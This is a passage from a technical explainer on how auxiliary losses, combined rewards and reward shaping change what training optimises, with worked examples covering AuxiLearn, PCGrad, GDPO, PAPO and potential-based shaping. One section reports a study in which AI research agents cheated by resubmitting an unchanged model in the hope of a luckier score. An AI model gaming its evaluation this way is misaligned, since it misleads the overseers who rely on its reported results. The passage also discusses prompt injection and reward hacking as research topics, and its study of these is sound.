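| Cars | 59.2 | 59.6 | 64.4 |

AuxiLearn did best on all six datasets, but not all of the gain came from the search. Labels from an untrained network produced more than half of the gain on CIFAR-10 and almost none of it on cats and dogs.

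The search uses some of the scarce labels, as tuning a weight by hand does. Choosing a few numbers in a loss usually takes fewer labels than training a network, but the search can still overfit. Navon and colleagues construct a case where an added loss with a single adjustable number can fit arbitrary labels in both the training and the held-back data.

Trying many candidate losses also makes it easier to mistake luck for progress. Suppose the company trains reward models on weak labels using 150 different losses, then compares them on its four hundred ratings. If every model really ranks 70% of pairs correctly, each measured accuracy would typically be off by about 2.3 points. If these errors were independent, the best of the 150 would appear to score about 76%, although no loss was better than the others.

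### AI agents that choose losses for other models

An AI agent can also run the outer loop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. They assigned teams of these agents to small open models with known faults, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistakes. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five tests of the fault. It repeated this for up to 48 hours.

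On two of the ten faults, the agents changed the loss from imitating example answers to preference optimisation when the latter scored better. On power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. When Chen and colleagues restricted either the objective or the data in one of the runs, the choice of objective mattered more than the data.

The best method for reducing deception seems to be an exception, because it uses one ordinary cross-entropy loss. However, its training data combine six families of examples. The average loss over all n examples is the same as a weighted sum:

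L = Σ (n_k / n) L_k

where n_k is the number of examples in family k and L_k is the average loss on them. Adding a family of examples therefore adds a loss, and the number of examples sets its weight. One of the families trains the model to correct false statements in the prompt, and the agent doubled its weight by using each example twice. Other families train the model to follow formatting instructions and to keep answering ordinary questions as before. They protect its other abilities and so work as auxiliary losses. This method closed 82% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

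Such a search improves whatever it measures, which may not be the target. When one team had only one test of prompt injection (a model wrongly obeying instructions hidden in its data), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two tests the team hadn't used, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Using several tests worked better. In the main experiment, the top method for each of the ten faults also did better than the original model on a test the agents had never seen.

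Chen and colleagues note that picking the best of about 150 methods inflates that method's score. Some of the agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier result, which accounted for 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating.

All of this depends on good tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated research could then contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers could wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

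### Cost functions in the brain

Evolution can also act as an outer loop. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, hypothesise that the brain optimises many cost functions (losses). These would vary between brain areas, change as an animal grows up, and train specialised structures rather than one uniform network.

Their reasoning is close to the four-premise argument. An animal gets few labelled examples and a huge amount of other experience, but there is no reason to expect a general-purpose learning algorithm to pick out what the animal needs to know, in the order it needs to know it. Evolution would have to supply a suitable sequence of cost functions. For example, a duckling first learns to recognise its parent, then uses this to learn other skills, such as foraging. Similarly, an area of the brain might first learn to detect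 faces with a crude rule, such as two dots above a line, and later learn to recognise expressions using signals from other areas.

Marblestone and colleagues point out that people's movements often come close to minimising effort and risk. This is weak evidence, because an analyst can find a cost function to fit any behaviour. They also acknowledge that almost any process can look like optimisation, including the laws of physics. Their more specific claim is that the brain can work out how much each neuron contributed to an overall result, even through many layers, and adjust that neuron accordingly. Scientists once widely considered this biologically implausible. The paper describes several mechanisms that could do it, but doesn't establish that brains work this way. Some learning doesn't need such a mechanism, and genes may fix some circuits almost completely.

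If the hypothesis is right, it mainly supports the outer-loop version of the argument, because evolution selects the cost functions and the animal inherits them. But Marblestone and colleagues think learning also shapes the parts of the brain that compute these functions, in which case a brain would partly produce its own training signals.

### Whether pretraining makes extra losses unnecessary

Pretraining on a vast amount of data may already give a large model all the features that an extra loss could teach it. If so, further losses would add little, but most of the argument for them would still hold, because pretraining is itself training on a loss over experience that is easy to collect.

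AuxiLearn's main bird experiment partly tests whether extra losses help an already capable system, because its network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Navon and colleagues added losses for predicting 312 visual attributes that non-experts can label, such as bill shape, and let the outer loop learn how to combine them. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 47.1% with five labelled images per species, and from 54.8% to 59.0% with ten. The extra losses therefore still helped after pretraining, but they helped less when there were more labels. The network was small even for 2020, so the result may not apply to today's largest models.

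The weak-to-strong experiments used much larger models. Extra training on the text of the answers improved reward modelling, even though the student models had already been pretrained on enormous amounts of text. This is better evidence against the objection, though it dates from 2023 and covers one kind of task.

Some added terms also change where an agent goes and what it encounters, which features can't do. The best reward for the worm-eating bird changed where the bird went, and so which worms it found, without improving its perception or memory. A pretrained agent with excellent features could still get stuck in one corridor.

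### When a system changes its own loss

A limited form of self-modification already exists. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) describes teams in which each agent uses gradients to learn its own reward function from experience, while also planning how to act. But the designers built this procedure into the agents and decided what counted as good team performance, which the agents could not change.

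To give itself a good extra loss, a language model would need to think of one, have access to its own training, and have a trustworthy way to measure the results. The company's finished assistant lacks the last two because its parameters no longer change. Chen and colleagues' agents could run training and measure the results reliably, but they were training other models.

Their closest approach to self-modification still involved two different models: Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model from the same developer. The Sonnet-trained version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet could create training data but could not propose new training methods. This still gave it some control over the training objective, because the mix of examples determines how heavily each kind counts.

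The four-premise argument applies to a system that can change its loss but not the test of its performance, because that system is in much the same position as an outer loop. If the system can also change the test, the argument no longer gives any reason to expect better performance on the target, because the system could raise its score just as well by making the test easier.

Even with a fixed test, the system would have to keep measuring. A bird that wants worms but has no memory has good reason to train itself on a reward for restlessness. If it later gained a perfect memory, the old reward would still favour neglected squares over worms by almost seven to one, and could send the bird back to corridors it knows are empty. The bird would have to keep counting worms to discover that the reward no longer helped it find them.

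## How the terms are combined and weighted

Most of the training objectives described so far are weighted sums with fixed weights. A weighted sum is simple and takes little compute, but it can't express every preference designers might have.

Suppose the company scores its assistant for correctness and for brevity, and training can produce only three policies. Every answer scores (1, 0) under the first policy, (0, 1) under the second and (0.45, 0.45) under the third. The designers prefer the third because it is the only one that scores above zero on both. With a weight of w on correctness and 1 − w on brevity, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the third policy. If it scored 0.55 on both, it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

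This doesn't matter if the designers care only about average scores. Tossing a coin before each question to choose between the first two policies gives an average of 0.5 on both scores, which beats the third policy's 0.45. But each answer would be either correct and rambling or short and wrong. Designers who want the third policy need a different rule, such as grading each answer by the lower of its two scores, which gives the third policy 0.45 and the coin toss 0.

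### Fixed weights as exchange rates

A fixed weight sets how large an increase in one loss is acceptable for a given decrease in another. Examples are the KL weight in InstructGPT and the weights on two auxiliary losses used to train large language models.

One of these losses balances the work of experts. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks one or a few of them for each token. The experts that the router picks early on learn fastest, which makes the router pick them even more, and the rest may learn almost nothing. A common remedy, in the version with one expert per token, is the auxiliary loss

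L_balance = N Σ f_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives to that expert. With four experts, the loss is 1 if they share the work equally and 4 if one of them does everything. At an illustrative weight of 0.01, the difference is worth 0.03 in the total. Training would thus still favour a completely lopsided router if it lowered the next-token loss by more than 0.03.

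Multi-token prediction adds a second loss. An extra output uses the model's features to predict the token after next, and the training objective becomes L_next + λ L_second. With λ = 0.1, a decrease of 0.2 in L_second offsets an increase of 0.02 in L_next. Developers can remove the extra output after training or keep it to draft text faster, but its effect on the shared features remains. If they lower λ during training, no single weighted sum describes the whole run.

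### Weights that depend on the losses

When the weights are fixed, each loss term's influence depends on its units. If engineers switch from measuring depth in metres to centimetres, the squared error grows by a factor of 10,000, and so does its influence relative to the network's other losses. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) proposes learning the loss weights together with the network's other parameters.

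Simply making the weights trainable doesn't work, because the easiest way to reduce a weighted sum is to shrink all the weights to zero. Kendall and his colleagues instead treated each task as having noise of unknown variance s_k. For a squared-error loss L_k, their objective includes

L_k / (2s_k) + ½ log s_k

A large s_k reduces the weight on the loss, but the logarithm charges for it. Setting the derivative with respect to s_k to zero gives s_k = L_k. Substituting this back leaves ½ + ½ log L_k, so if the variances keep up with the losses, training minimises

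Σ ½ log L_k

This has the same minimum as the product of the losses. The method looks like a way of choosing weights for a sum, but it replaces the sum with a different objective. (For classification, an approximation in the paper also leads to ½ log L_k plus a constant.)

The logarithm solves the problem of units, because multiplying a loss by 10,000 only adds a constant. It also changes which model is best. In the earlier example, one parameter setting had a main loss of 0.30 and a text loss of 3.0, and the other had 0.35 and 2.0. Which was better depended on the text weight. Under uncertainty weighting the second is better, because the product of its losses is 0.70 rather than 0.90, although no designer chose that trade-off between the losses.

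Kendall and colleagues trained a network on small versions of street photographs to classify each pixel and estimate its depth. The depth error was 0.533 with learned loss weights, 0.573 with the best fixed weights they tried, and 0.640 when the network learned depth alone. Some of the gain over fixed weights may come from an effect like changing the learning rate, because learned weights can grow or shrink together, whereas the fixed weights only shifted emphasis between the two tasks.

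The rule suits auxiliary losses less well because it treats them the same as the main loss. Reducing an auxiliary loss from 0.01 to 0.001 counts exactly as much as reducing the main loss from 1 to 0.1. An easy auxiliary task therefore gains more and more weight as its loss approaches zero, even though it doesn't need to be learned that well. s_k measures all of the network's remaining error on a task, whether it comes from noise in the data or from things the network hasn't learned yet.

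### Changing the gradients

Another family of methods leaves the losses alone and changes how training combines their gradients. For each loss, let g be the direction in which a small step lowers that loss fastest, with a longer g for a faster fall. Suppose two shared parameters have

g_main = (1, 0) and g_aux = (−1, 1)

The directions conflict because a step along g_aux raises the main loss. Their sum is (0, 1), and a step along it lowers the auxiliary loss but doesn't lower the main one. With an auxiliary weight above 1, the combined step would raise the main loss.

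*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) uses the auxiliary gradient only when its angle to the main-task gradient is at most 90 degrees. Here the angle is 135 degrees, so the method drops the auxiliary gradient and takes the step (1, 0).

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, which removes from each direction the part that opposes the other:

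main: (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

auxiliary: (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The combined step is (0.5, 1.5). When one goal has priority, *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version that leaves the main direction unchanged and trims only the auxiliary one. The table shows how fast each step improves the two losses.

| Rule | Step | Progress on main loss | Progress on auxiliary loss |
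|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Drop a conflicting auxiliary gradient | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| One-sided projection | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

AuxiNash, the method from Shamsian and colleagues, treats the losses as players bargaining over the direction of a step of fixed length. It picks the step that maximises

Σ p_k log(progress on loss k)

where p_k is the bargaining power of loss k. With equal power, the step in this example is (0.38, 0.92). If the main loss has 80% of the power, it is (0.57, 0.82). Even as the main loss's share approaches 100%, the step only approaches (0.71, 0.71), because the logarithm rules out any step that sets a player back. Multiplying the auxiliary loss by ten changes nothing, since that only adds a constant. Shamsian and colleagues learn the powers with an outer loop that measures the main loss on held-out data, much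 as AuxiLearn does.

These rules also affect where training ends. Du and colleagues give an example with one parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². The plain sum has its minimum at θ = 5. With their rule, training ends at 10, the best value for the main loss, because the two gradients conflict everywhere between 0 and 10 and the rule drops the auxiliary gradient when they conflict. PCGrad can stop anywhere in that range. With a single parameter, conflicting gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so each projection removes the whole gradient and the step is zero. If training starts at −20 and takes small steps, it stops just past 0, and if it starts at 20, it stops just below 10.

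At each of these stopping points, no small step would improve both losses, and the convergence proof for PCGrad guarantees nothing more. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), the proof covers only two tasks with convex losses, and PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, their own rule converges to a local minimum of the main loss, but also that its steps need not follow the gradient of any loss. A developer who uses such a rule may therefore have no formula for the training objective and be able to describe only the procedure.

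The proof also doesn't cover speed, and gradients from small batches of data are noisy. Du and colleagues tested the rule by training a network to recognise one class of photographs, with another class as the auxiliary task. When the classes were similar, such as trimarans and catamarans, the rule kept the benefit of the extra task. When they were unrelated, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, the rule didn't block the harmful gradient until around step 15,000, but accuracy eventually recovered to the level reached by training on the main task alone.

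### Whether conflict is the problem

All of these methods assume that conflicting gradients do harm. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ForkMerge*, using images in several styles. The target task was either paintings or quick sketches, and the auxiliary task was all the other styles. Starting from the same partly trained network, they took one step with different weights on the auxiliary task and measured how performance on validation images changed. Conflict predicted harm poorly, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely.

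They suggest that conflict can slow the fall of the training loss while reducing overfitting. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced the auxiliary task with a penalty on large parameters. That penalty often opposes the main gradient, and engineers use it because it improves performance on new data. A single step can't show how an auxiliary task shapes features over a long run, but the penalty shows that conflict needn't be harmful. A rule that always discards conflicting gradients would also discard some useful regularisation.

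Jiang and colleagues found that harm was more likely when the auxiliary task pulled the training data further from the test data. For paintings, a small weight on the other styles helped and a large one hurt, while for sketches every weight they tried hurt. Their method trains one copy of the network on the target task and another on both tasks. At regular intervals, it searches for the mixture of the two sets of parameters that performs best on validation data, then continues training from there. The mixture can leave out the second copy if the auxiliary task doesn't help. The method therefore relies on validation results instead of gradients to assess the auxiliary task, but it requires training two copies and using some trusted labels for validation.

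*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) compared elaborate multi-task methods with weighted sums of the task losses on a range of language and vision tasks. With suitable fixed weights, the sums matched the elaborate methods both in training and on new data. The paper attributes some earlier claims of improvement to poorly tuned baselines. It covers only supervised learning and leaves open whether the result holds for reinforcement learning.

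Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, went further by weighting all the losses equally instead of tuning the weights. They added the losses together and used standard techniques to regularise and stabilise the network. This matched or beat the complex methods in common supervised and reinforcement-learning tests. Most of those methods need a separate gradient for every task, which takes more memory and time. Kurin and colleagues argue that many of these methods work partly as regularisers, which would explain why ordinary regularisation can replace them.

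These results suggest that a developer should try a few fixed weights before anything more elaborate, but they don't show that equal weights are safe for auxiliary losses. Designers of multi-task systems want every task done well, whereas a developer who adds an auxiliary loss cares only about the main task, so the best weight for the auxiliary loss may be tiny or zero. The best weight also depends on how much data there is, as in the estimation example.

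Searching for good weights may take less compute than it sounds. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best weights were fairly consistent across networks of different depths and widths. For one pair of image datasets, the best weight always fell between 0.2 and 0.4. A developer might therefore tune the weights on a small network and reuse them on a larger one, at least within the range of sizes the paper tested. It is still unclear why particular weights work. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) observe that good weights tend to go with gradients of similar size, and use this to choose weights without an exhaustive search.

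### Several rewards for one language model

In reinforcement learning, developers often combine rewards instead of losses. A company might reward an assistant for correct answers, for the right format and for staying under a length limit. The usual approach is to add these rewards up and apply GRPO, which gives each answer in a group an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

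The advantage sets how strongly training raises an answer's probability, or lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that the division discards information. Suppose each question gets two answers and there are two yes-or-no rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer now earns both rewards. With only two answers, weights on the rewards can matter only by changing which answer has the higher total.

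GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Reward totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then normalises over the whole batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues describe three answers with a total reward of 1 each, where the first two earn the same reward and the third earns the other. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because each reward is 1 minus the other and their normalised values cancel. Liu and colleagues state that the advantages would be non-zero.

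In the GDPO paper's experiments, GDPO outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. On AIME competition problems, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another, while keeping more answers short. The paper also tested GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 had dropped. This change also separates reward totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but in the tool-use runs the model then failed to learn the required format.

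GDPO leaves open how to make one reward more important than another. Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than the rest, the model often pursues it regardless of the weights. One likely reason is that when all the answers to a hard question are wrong, the correctness reward gives no signal, so any remaining signal comes from the format or length rewards.

### Giving one reward priority

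Normalising each reward separately can even make the wrong one dominate. Suppose the assistant gives 16 answers to a question. Seven are correct and short, one is correct but over the length limit, and eight are wrong and short. The table shows the advantages under four rules, with equal weights on correctness and length.

| Rule | Correct, short (7) | Correct, long (1) | Wrong, short (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
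| GRPO on the sum | 1.10 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 1.22 | −2.78 | −0.72 |
| GRPO, with length counted only if correct | 1.06 | 0.06 | −0.94 |
| PAPO | 1.08 | −0.18 | −0.92 |

GRPO scores the long correct answer the same as a wrong one, because both have a total reward of 1. GDPO scores it much lower. Breaking the length limit is rare in this group, so the length reward has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it turns a single violation into a penalty of 3.75, while being correct adds only 0.97.

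Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, use the term "advantage priority inversion" for cases where a lesser reward reverses the sign that the main reward would have given the advantage. They argue that a smaller weight on the lesser reward makes such reversals rarer but can't rule them out in general. With yes-or-no rewards and a fixed group size, however, a small enough weight stops wrong answers from outranking correct ones. For GDPO with groups of 16 answers, any length weight below 0.48 achieves this, and with groups of 64 the limit is about 0.25. A smaller weight also weakens the push towards brevity on every question, including those where the two rewards don't conflict.

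The third row of the table uses gating, which Liu and colleagues recommend. The lesser reward counts only when the main reward reaches a threshold, so a wrong answer earns nothing for being short. Gating can express preferences that no weighted sum can. But it treats all wrong answers alike, even if some are better than others and training could use the difference.

PAPO, the method from Yuan and colleagues, is a softer alternative. It normalises the two rewards separately, as GDPO does, and then combines the advantages by one of two formulas:

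if they agree in sign: A = A_main + α A_aux

if they disagree: A = A_main × (1 − tanh(α|A_aux| / |A_main|))

For positive inputs, tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so a conflicting length advantage can shrink the correctness advantage almost to zero but can't reverse it. In the example, with α = 1, the long correct answer gets an advantage of 0.001. The group average is slightly higher, so a final centring step moves the answer's advantage just below zero, still well above those of the wrong answers.

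Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They added a second reward for staying within 8,000 tokens and averaged the results over six tests. They also tried a version of PAPO for PPO that applies the same rule to each token.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| PPO, rewards added | 43.6% | 76.9% |
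| PPO with PAPO | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| GRPO, rewards added | 51.0% | 81.2% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% |
| GRPO with PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% |

The ordinary methods made the model briefer but less accurate, while PAPO made it briefer and more accurate. The size of the gain is less certain, because two of the six tests are AIME papers with only 30 problems each, and they account for 5.0 of the 8.9 points by which PAPO beat GRPO. The conflict between objectives also depends on the task. In a separate experiment on tool use, all the methods made the model more accurate with far fewer tool calls, and PAPO led GRPO by about two points.

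ORPG, from Fang and colleagues, computes a full gradient for each reward and combines the gradients instead of the advantages. When the gradients conflict and one reward has priority, it uses the one-sided projection described earlier. When they agree, it makes their contributions more even without changing the overall length of the step. For example, it moves a 4:1 ratio of gradient lengths towards 2:1, and moves it further the more closely the gradients agree.

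Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to give correct answers within 4,000 tokens. ORPG reached an average accuracy of 66.7% on five mathematics tests, 1.1 points above the starting model, with answers that were 19% shorter. GRPO, GDPO and a third method shortened answers much more, but their accuracy fell to between 59% and 61%. ORPG's gradient rules may not be the only cause of its results, because it also compares lengths only among correct answers, which is a form of gating. Without the conflict rule, ORPG's accuracy was 1.2 points lower, about the same as the starting model's.

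Another experiment gave helpfulness and harmlessness equal priority. ORPG scored 5.59 on helpfulness and 6.90 on harmlessness, while the best of the other methods scored 5.17 and 6.46. Removing the conflict rule barely changed ORPG's scores, but removing the rule for agreeing gradients lowered them to 5.21 and 6.71. The two gradients mostly agreed in this experiment, although helpfulness and harmlessness are often described as competing goals. When the gradients were simply summed, they never conflicted, so PCGrad had nothing to correct. The scores come from learned models like those that supplied the rewards, so higher scores show better optimisation of a surrogate and not necessarily a better assistant.

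### A practitioner's search agent

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward was the sum of five terms: the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, a bonus for basing the answer on retrieved text, and separate penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

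At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and it based 88% of its answers on retrieved text, but the share of exactly right answers had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected the limit on answer length and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

He then multiplied the four extra terms by a smooth gate:

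reward = F + F σ(F) × (extra terms)

F is the overlap score, from 0 to 1, and σ is the squashing function used in reward models. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an overlap of one half and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the agent stopped sacrificing correct answers to collect bonuses. The formula also cancels the penalties when the answer is completely wrong, so the agent isn't penalised for a long search that ends in such an answer. If nearly every answer is completely wrong, the gate is almost always 0 and the model learns almost nothing from the extra terms.

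Removing the extra terms also failed. A run that used only the overlap score collapsed by about step 600, with the agent making pointless searches.

Verma also tried normalising each of his rewards separately. He calls this method GDPO and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's method of the same name, although both start from the same idea. None of his four runs beat the gated sum. He attributes this to correlations between the rewards, since an agent that searches well also tends to search more and so receives a higher penalty. That is possible, but the runs are weak evidence for it. One has no recorded best score, one crashed, one ran out of memory at about step 213, and one had learned nothing by about step 250.

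Verma's runs were small and self-published, and used one or a few processors. His early evaluations had about 36 questions per dataset, and he estimates that each dataset's score could be off by 16 points either way, so some of the measured fall from 26.8% to 19.9% may be noise. The collapse that followed is harder to dismiss, because it happened again after he had removed the most obvious other cause.

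## When an added term moves the optimum

Verma's search agent gave up correct answers to collect bonuses, but it also collapsed when he removed the bonuses. A training run can fail for reasons unrelated to what its objective favours, so it helps to ask more narrowly whether an added term moves the optimum. It does if the solution that does best on the full training objective is no longer one that does best on the main loss alone. For several common kinds of term, a few lines of algebra show whether this happens.

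### When one solution minimises both losses

Suppose some parameter setting θ* minimises both the main loss and an auxiliary loss. Let m_main and m_aux be their minimum values, and let the weight λ be positive.

1. No setting can bring L_main + λL_aux below m_main + λm_aux, and θ* reaches that value, so θ* minimises the sum.
2. Any other setting that reaches it must also have L_main = m_main and L_aux = m_aux, because neither loss can go below its minimum to make up for an excess in the other.

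So every minimiser of the sum also minimises the main loss, whatever the weight. The auxiliary loss can still determine which setting is chosen among those that fit the company's few ratings equally well.

The proof needs a setting that minimises both losses, and a network with limited capacity may not have one. Suppose each input contains two unrelated numbers, u with variance 1 and v with variance 4. The main task is to report u and the auxiliary task is to report v. A network with two internal features can store both numbers and bring both losses to zero. A linear network with a single feature has to mix them. If a share p of the feature's variance comes from u, the lowest possible squared errors are 1 − p on the main task and 4p on the auxiliary task, so the total is

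1 − p + 4λp = 1 + (4λ − 1)p

When λ is below 0.25, the best choice is p = 1 and main-task performance does not suffer. Above 0.25, the best choice becomes p = 0, and the network discards everything it needs for the main task. A developer who tried weights of 0.1 and 0.2 would see no harm and might reasonably expect little harm from 0.3.

A larger network would solve this problem, but capacity doesn't help with a term whose minimum is in the wrong place. A penalty on large parameters is lowest when they are all zero, where the main loss is usually poor. There is a simple check for smooth losses. At a minimum of the main loss, its gradient is zero, so if the added term has a non-zero gradient there, the sum does too, and the minimum has moved. This is true for any positive weight, though a small weight usually moves it only a little. (In the one-feature network, the auxiliary loss happens to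 be level at p = 1, which is why small weights had no effect.)

### Auxiliary losses and auxiliary rewards

In reinforcement learning, a lot depends on which policy earns the extra reward. Jaderberg and colleagues write the control part of UNREAL's objective as

E_π[R] + λ Σ E_π_c[R_c]

where π is the playing policy, which earns the game's reward R, and each π_c is one of the pixel-changing policies, with its own reward R_c. If these policies had separate parameters, each could reach its own maximum, and the best playing policy would be the same as without the extra terms. They actually share much of the network, so, as Jaderberg and colleagues note, the agent must balance the game's reward against the auxiliary tasks. This is the capacity problem again, and a larger network reduces it.

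An auxiliary reward b changes the objective to

E_π[R + λb]

A single policy now has to earn both rewards. The agent can't walk to the goal and stay where the bonus is at the same time, however large the network is.

Curiosity bonuses are a common example. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* treats curiosity and auxiliary tasks as separate remedies for rare rewards and combines them in one agent. In a simple version of curiosity, the agent earns a bonus equal to its error in predicting what it will see next. As the agent learns to predict familiar rooms, the bonus there fades and the agent moves on. But if one room has a television showing random static, the agent never learns to predict the screen, so the bonus never fades.

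Suppose the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, and a reward of 1 is 20 steps away. Reaching it is worth 0.99^20, or about 0.82. A bonus of 0.01 per step for watching the static is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 if the agent watches forever. The optimal policy is therefore to watch the static, although each step earns only a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. UNREAL's playing policy, which is rewarded only with R, would gain nothing by watching.

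### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Some auxiliary rewards don't change the optimal policy, however heavily developers weight them. The best-known failure of a reward without this property comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away (quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning the bonus on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

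Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and moving from the last position to the goal gives 100. If every forward move along the row earns an extra 3, the direct trip earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. But moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that does this a thousand times before heading to the goal earns 1,106.

The remedy is to charge the agent for moving away as much as it earns for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the reward

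F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which the value of a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Over an episode that visits the states s_0, s_1, …, s_T, the discounted total of these added rewards is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that the final term also vanishes if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so the shaping changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies and the best policy unchanged.

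In Klassen's example, the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move back now carries an extra penalty of 3, so moving forward and back gives a net penalty of 2, the same as without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal. A bonus in another form can still be harmless, but showing this takes an argument specific to the environment. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), if the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the guarantee fails unless the agent adds the potential back when it chooses an action.

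### Same optimum, different learning

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how fast an agent finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) illustrates the difference. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. The paper compares an agent that receives the shaping reward with one that receives no shaping but adds Φ(s) to its initial Q-values. Given the same experience, the two agents make identical updates. If they choose actions according to the differences between Q-values, as nearly all agents do, they also behave identically.

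For these algorithms, a potential is therefore an initial guess about the value of each state. A perfect guess leaves almost nothing to learn, but Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested shaping with PPO, which doesn't use such a table. Their agent sees only a small area around itself and must cross a 9 × 9 grid. In one version, a line of lava with a single gap blocks the way, and stepping into lava ends the episode. They compared two potentials, one based on straight-line distance and the other on the length of the shortest open path, with a bonus that rewarded progress but didn't penalise moving away.

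In 20 runs with the bonus for progress alone, no agent learned the task. When progress is measured by straight-line distance, a round trip between two cells takes six actions, including turns, and repeating it indefinitely is worth about 2.0 in discounted bonuses. A direct trip of 20 steps is worth roughly 1.7, including the bonuses along the way. The agents therefore had much the same reason to circle as the bicycle agent.

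The shortest-path potential sped up learning in the lava task. The straight-line potential made no clear difference to learning speed, but it more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. This can happen because the theorem requires the potential to be 0 wherever an episode ends, including in lava. The potential is −1 at the start and rises towards 0 at the goal, so halfway there, a step into lava earns about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over the whole episode, the shaping total is the same for dying as for reaching the goal, so dying is never optimal. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to look that far ahead can still favour stepping into lava.

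Some agents with the shortest-path potential and a smaller field of view also got stuck in loops and never learned the version without lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus the formula gives for standing still, but shifting the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty didn't fix the problem.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty on a language model is an auxiliary reward that doesn't cancel, and developers add it because they want a different optimum. For a single question, the policy π maximises

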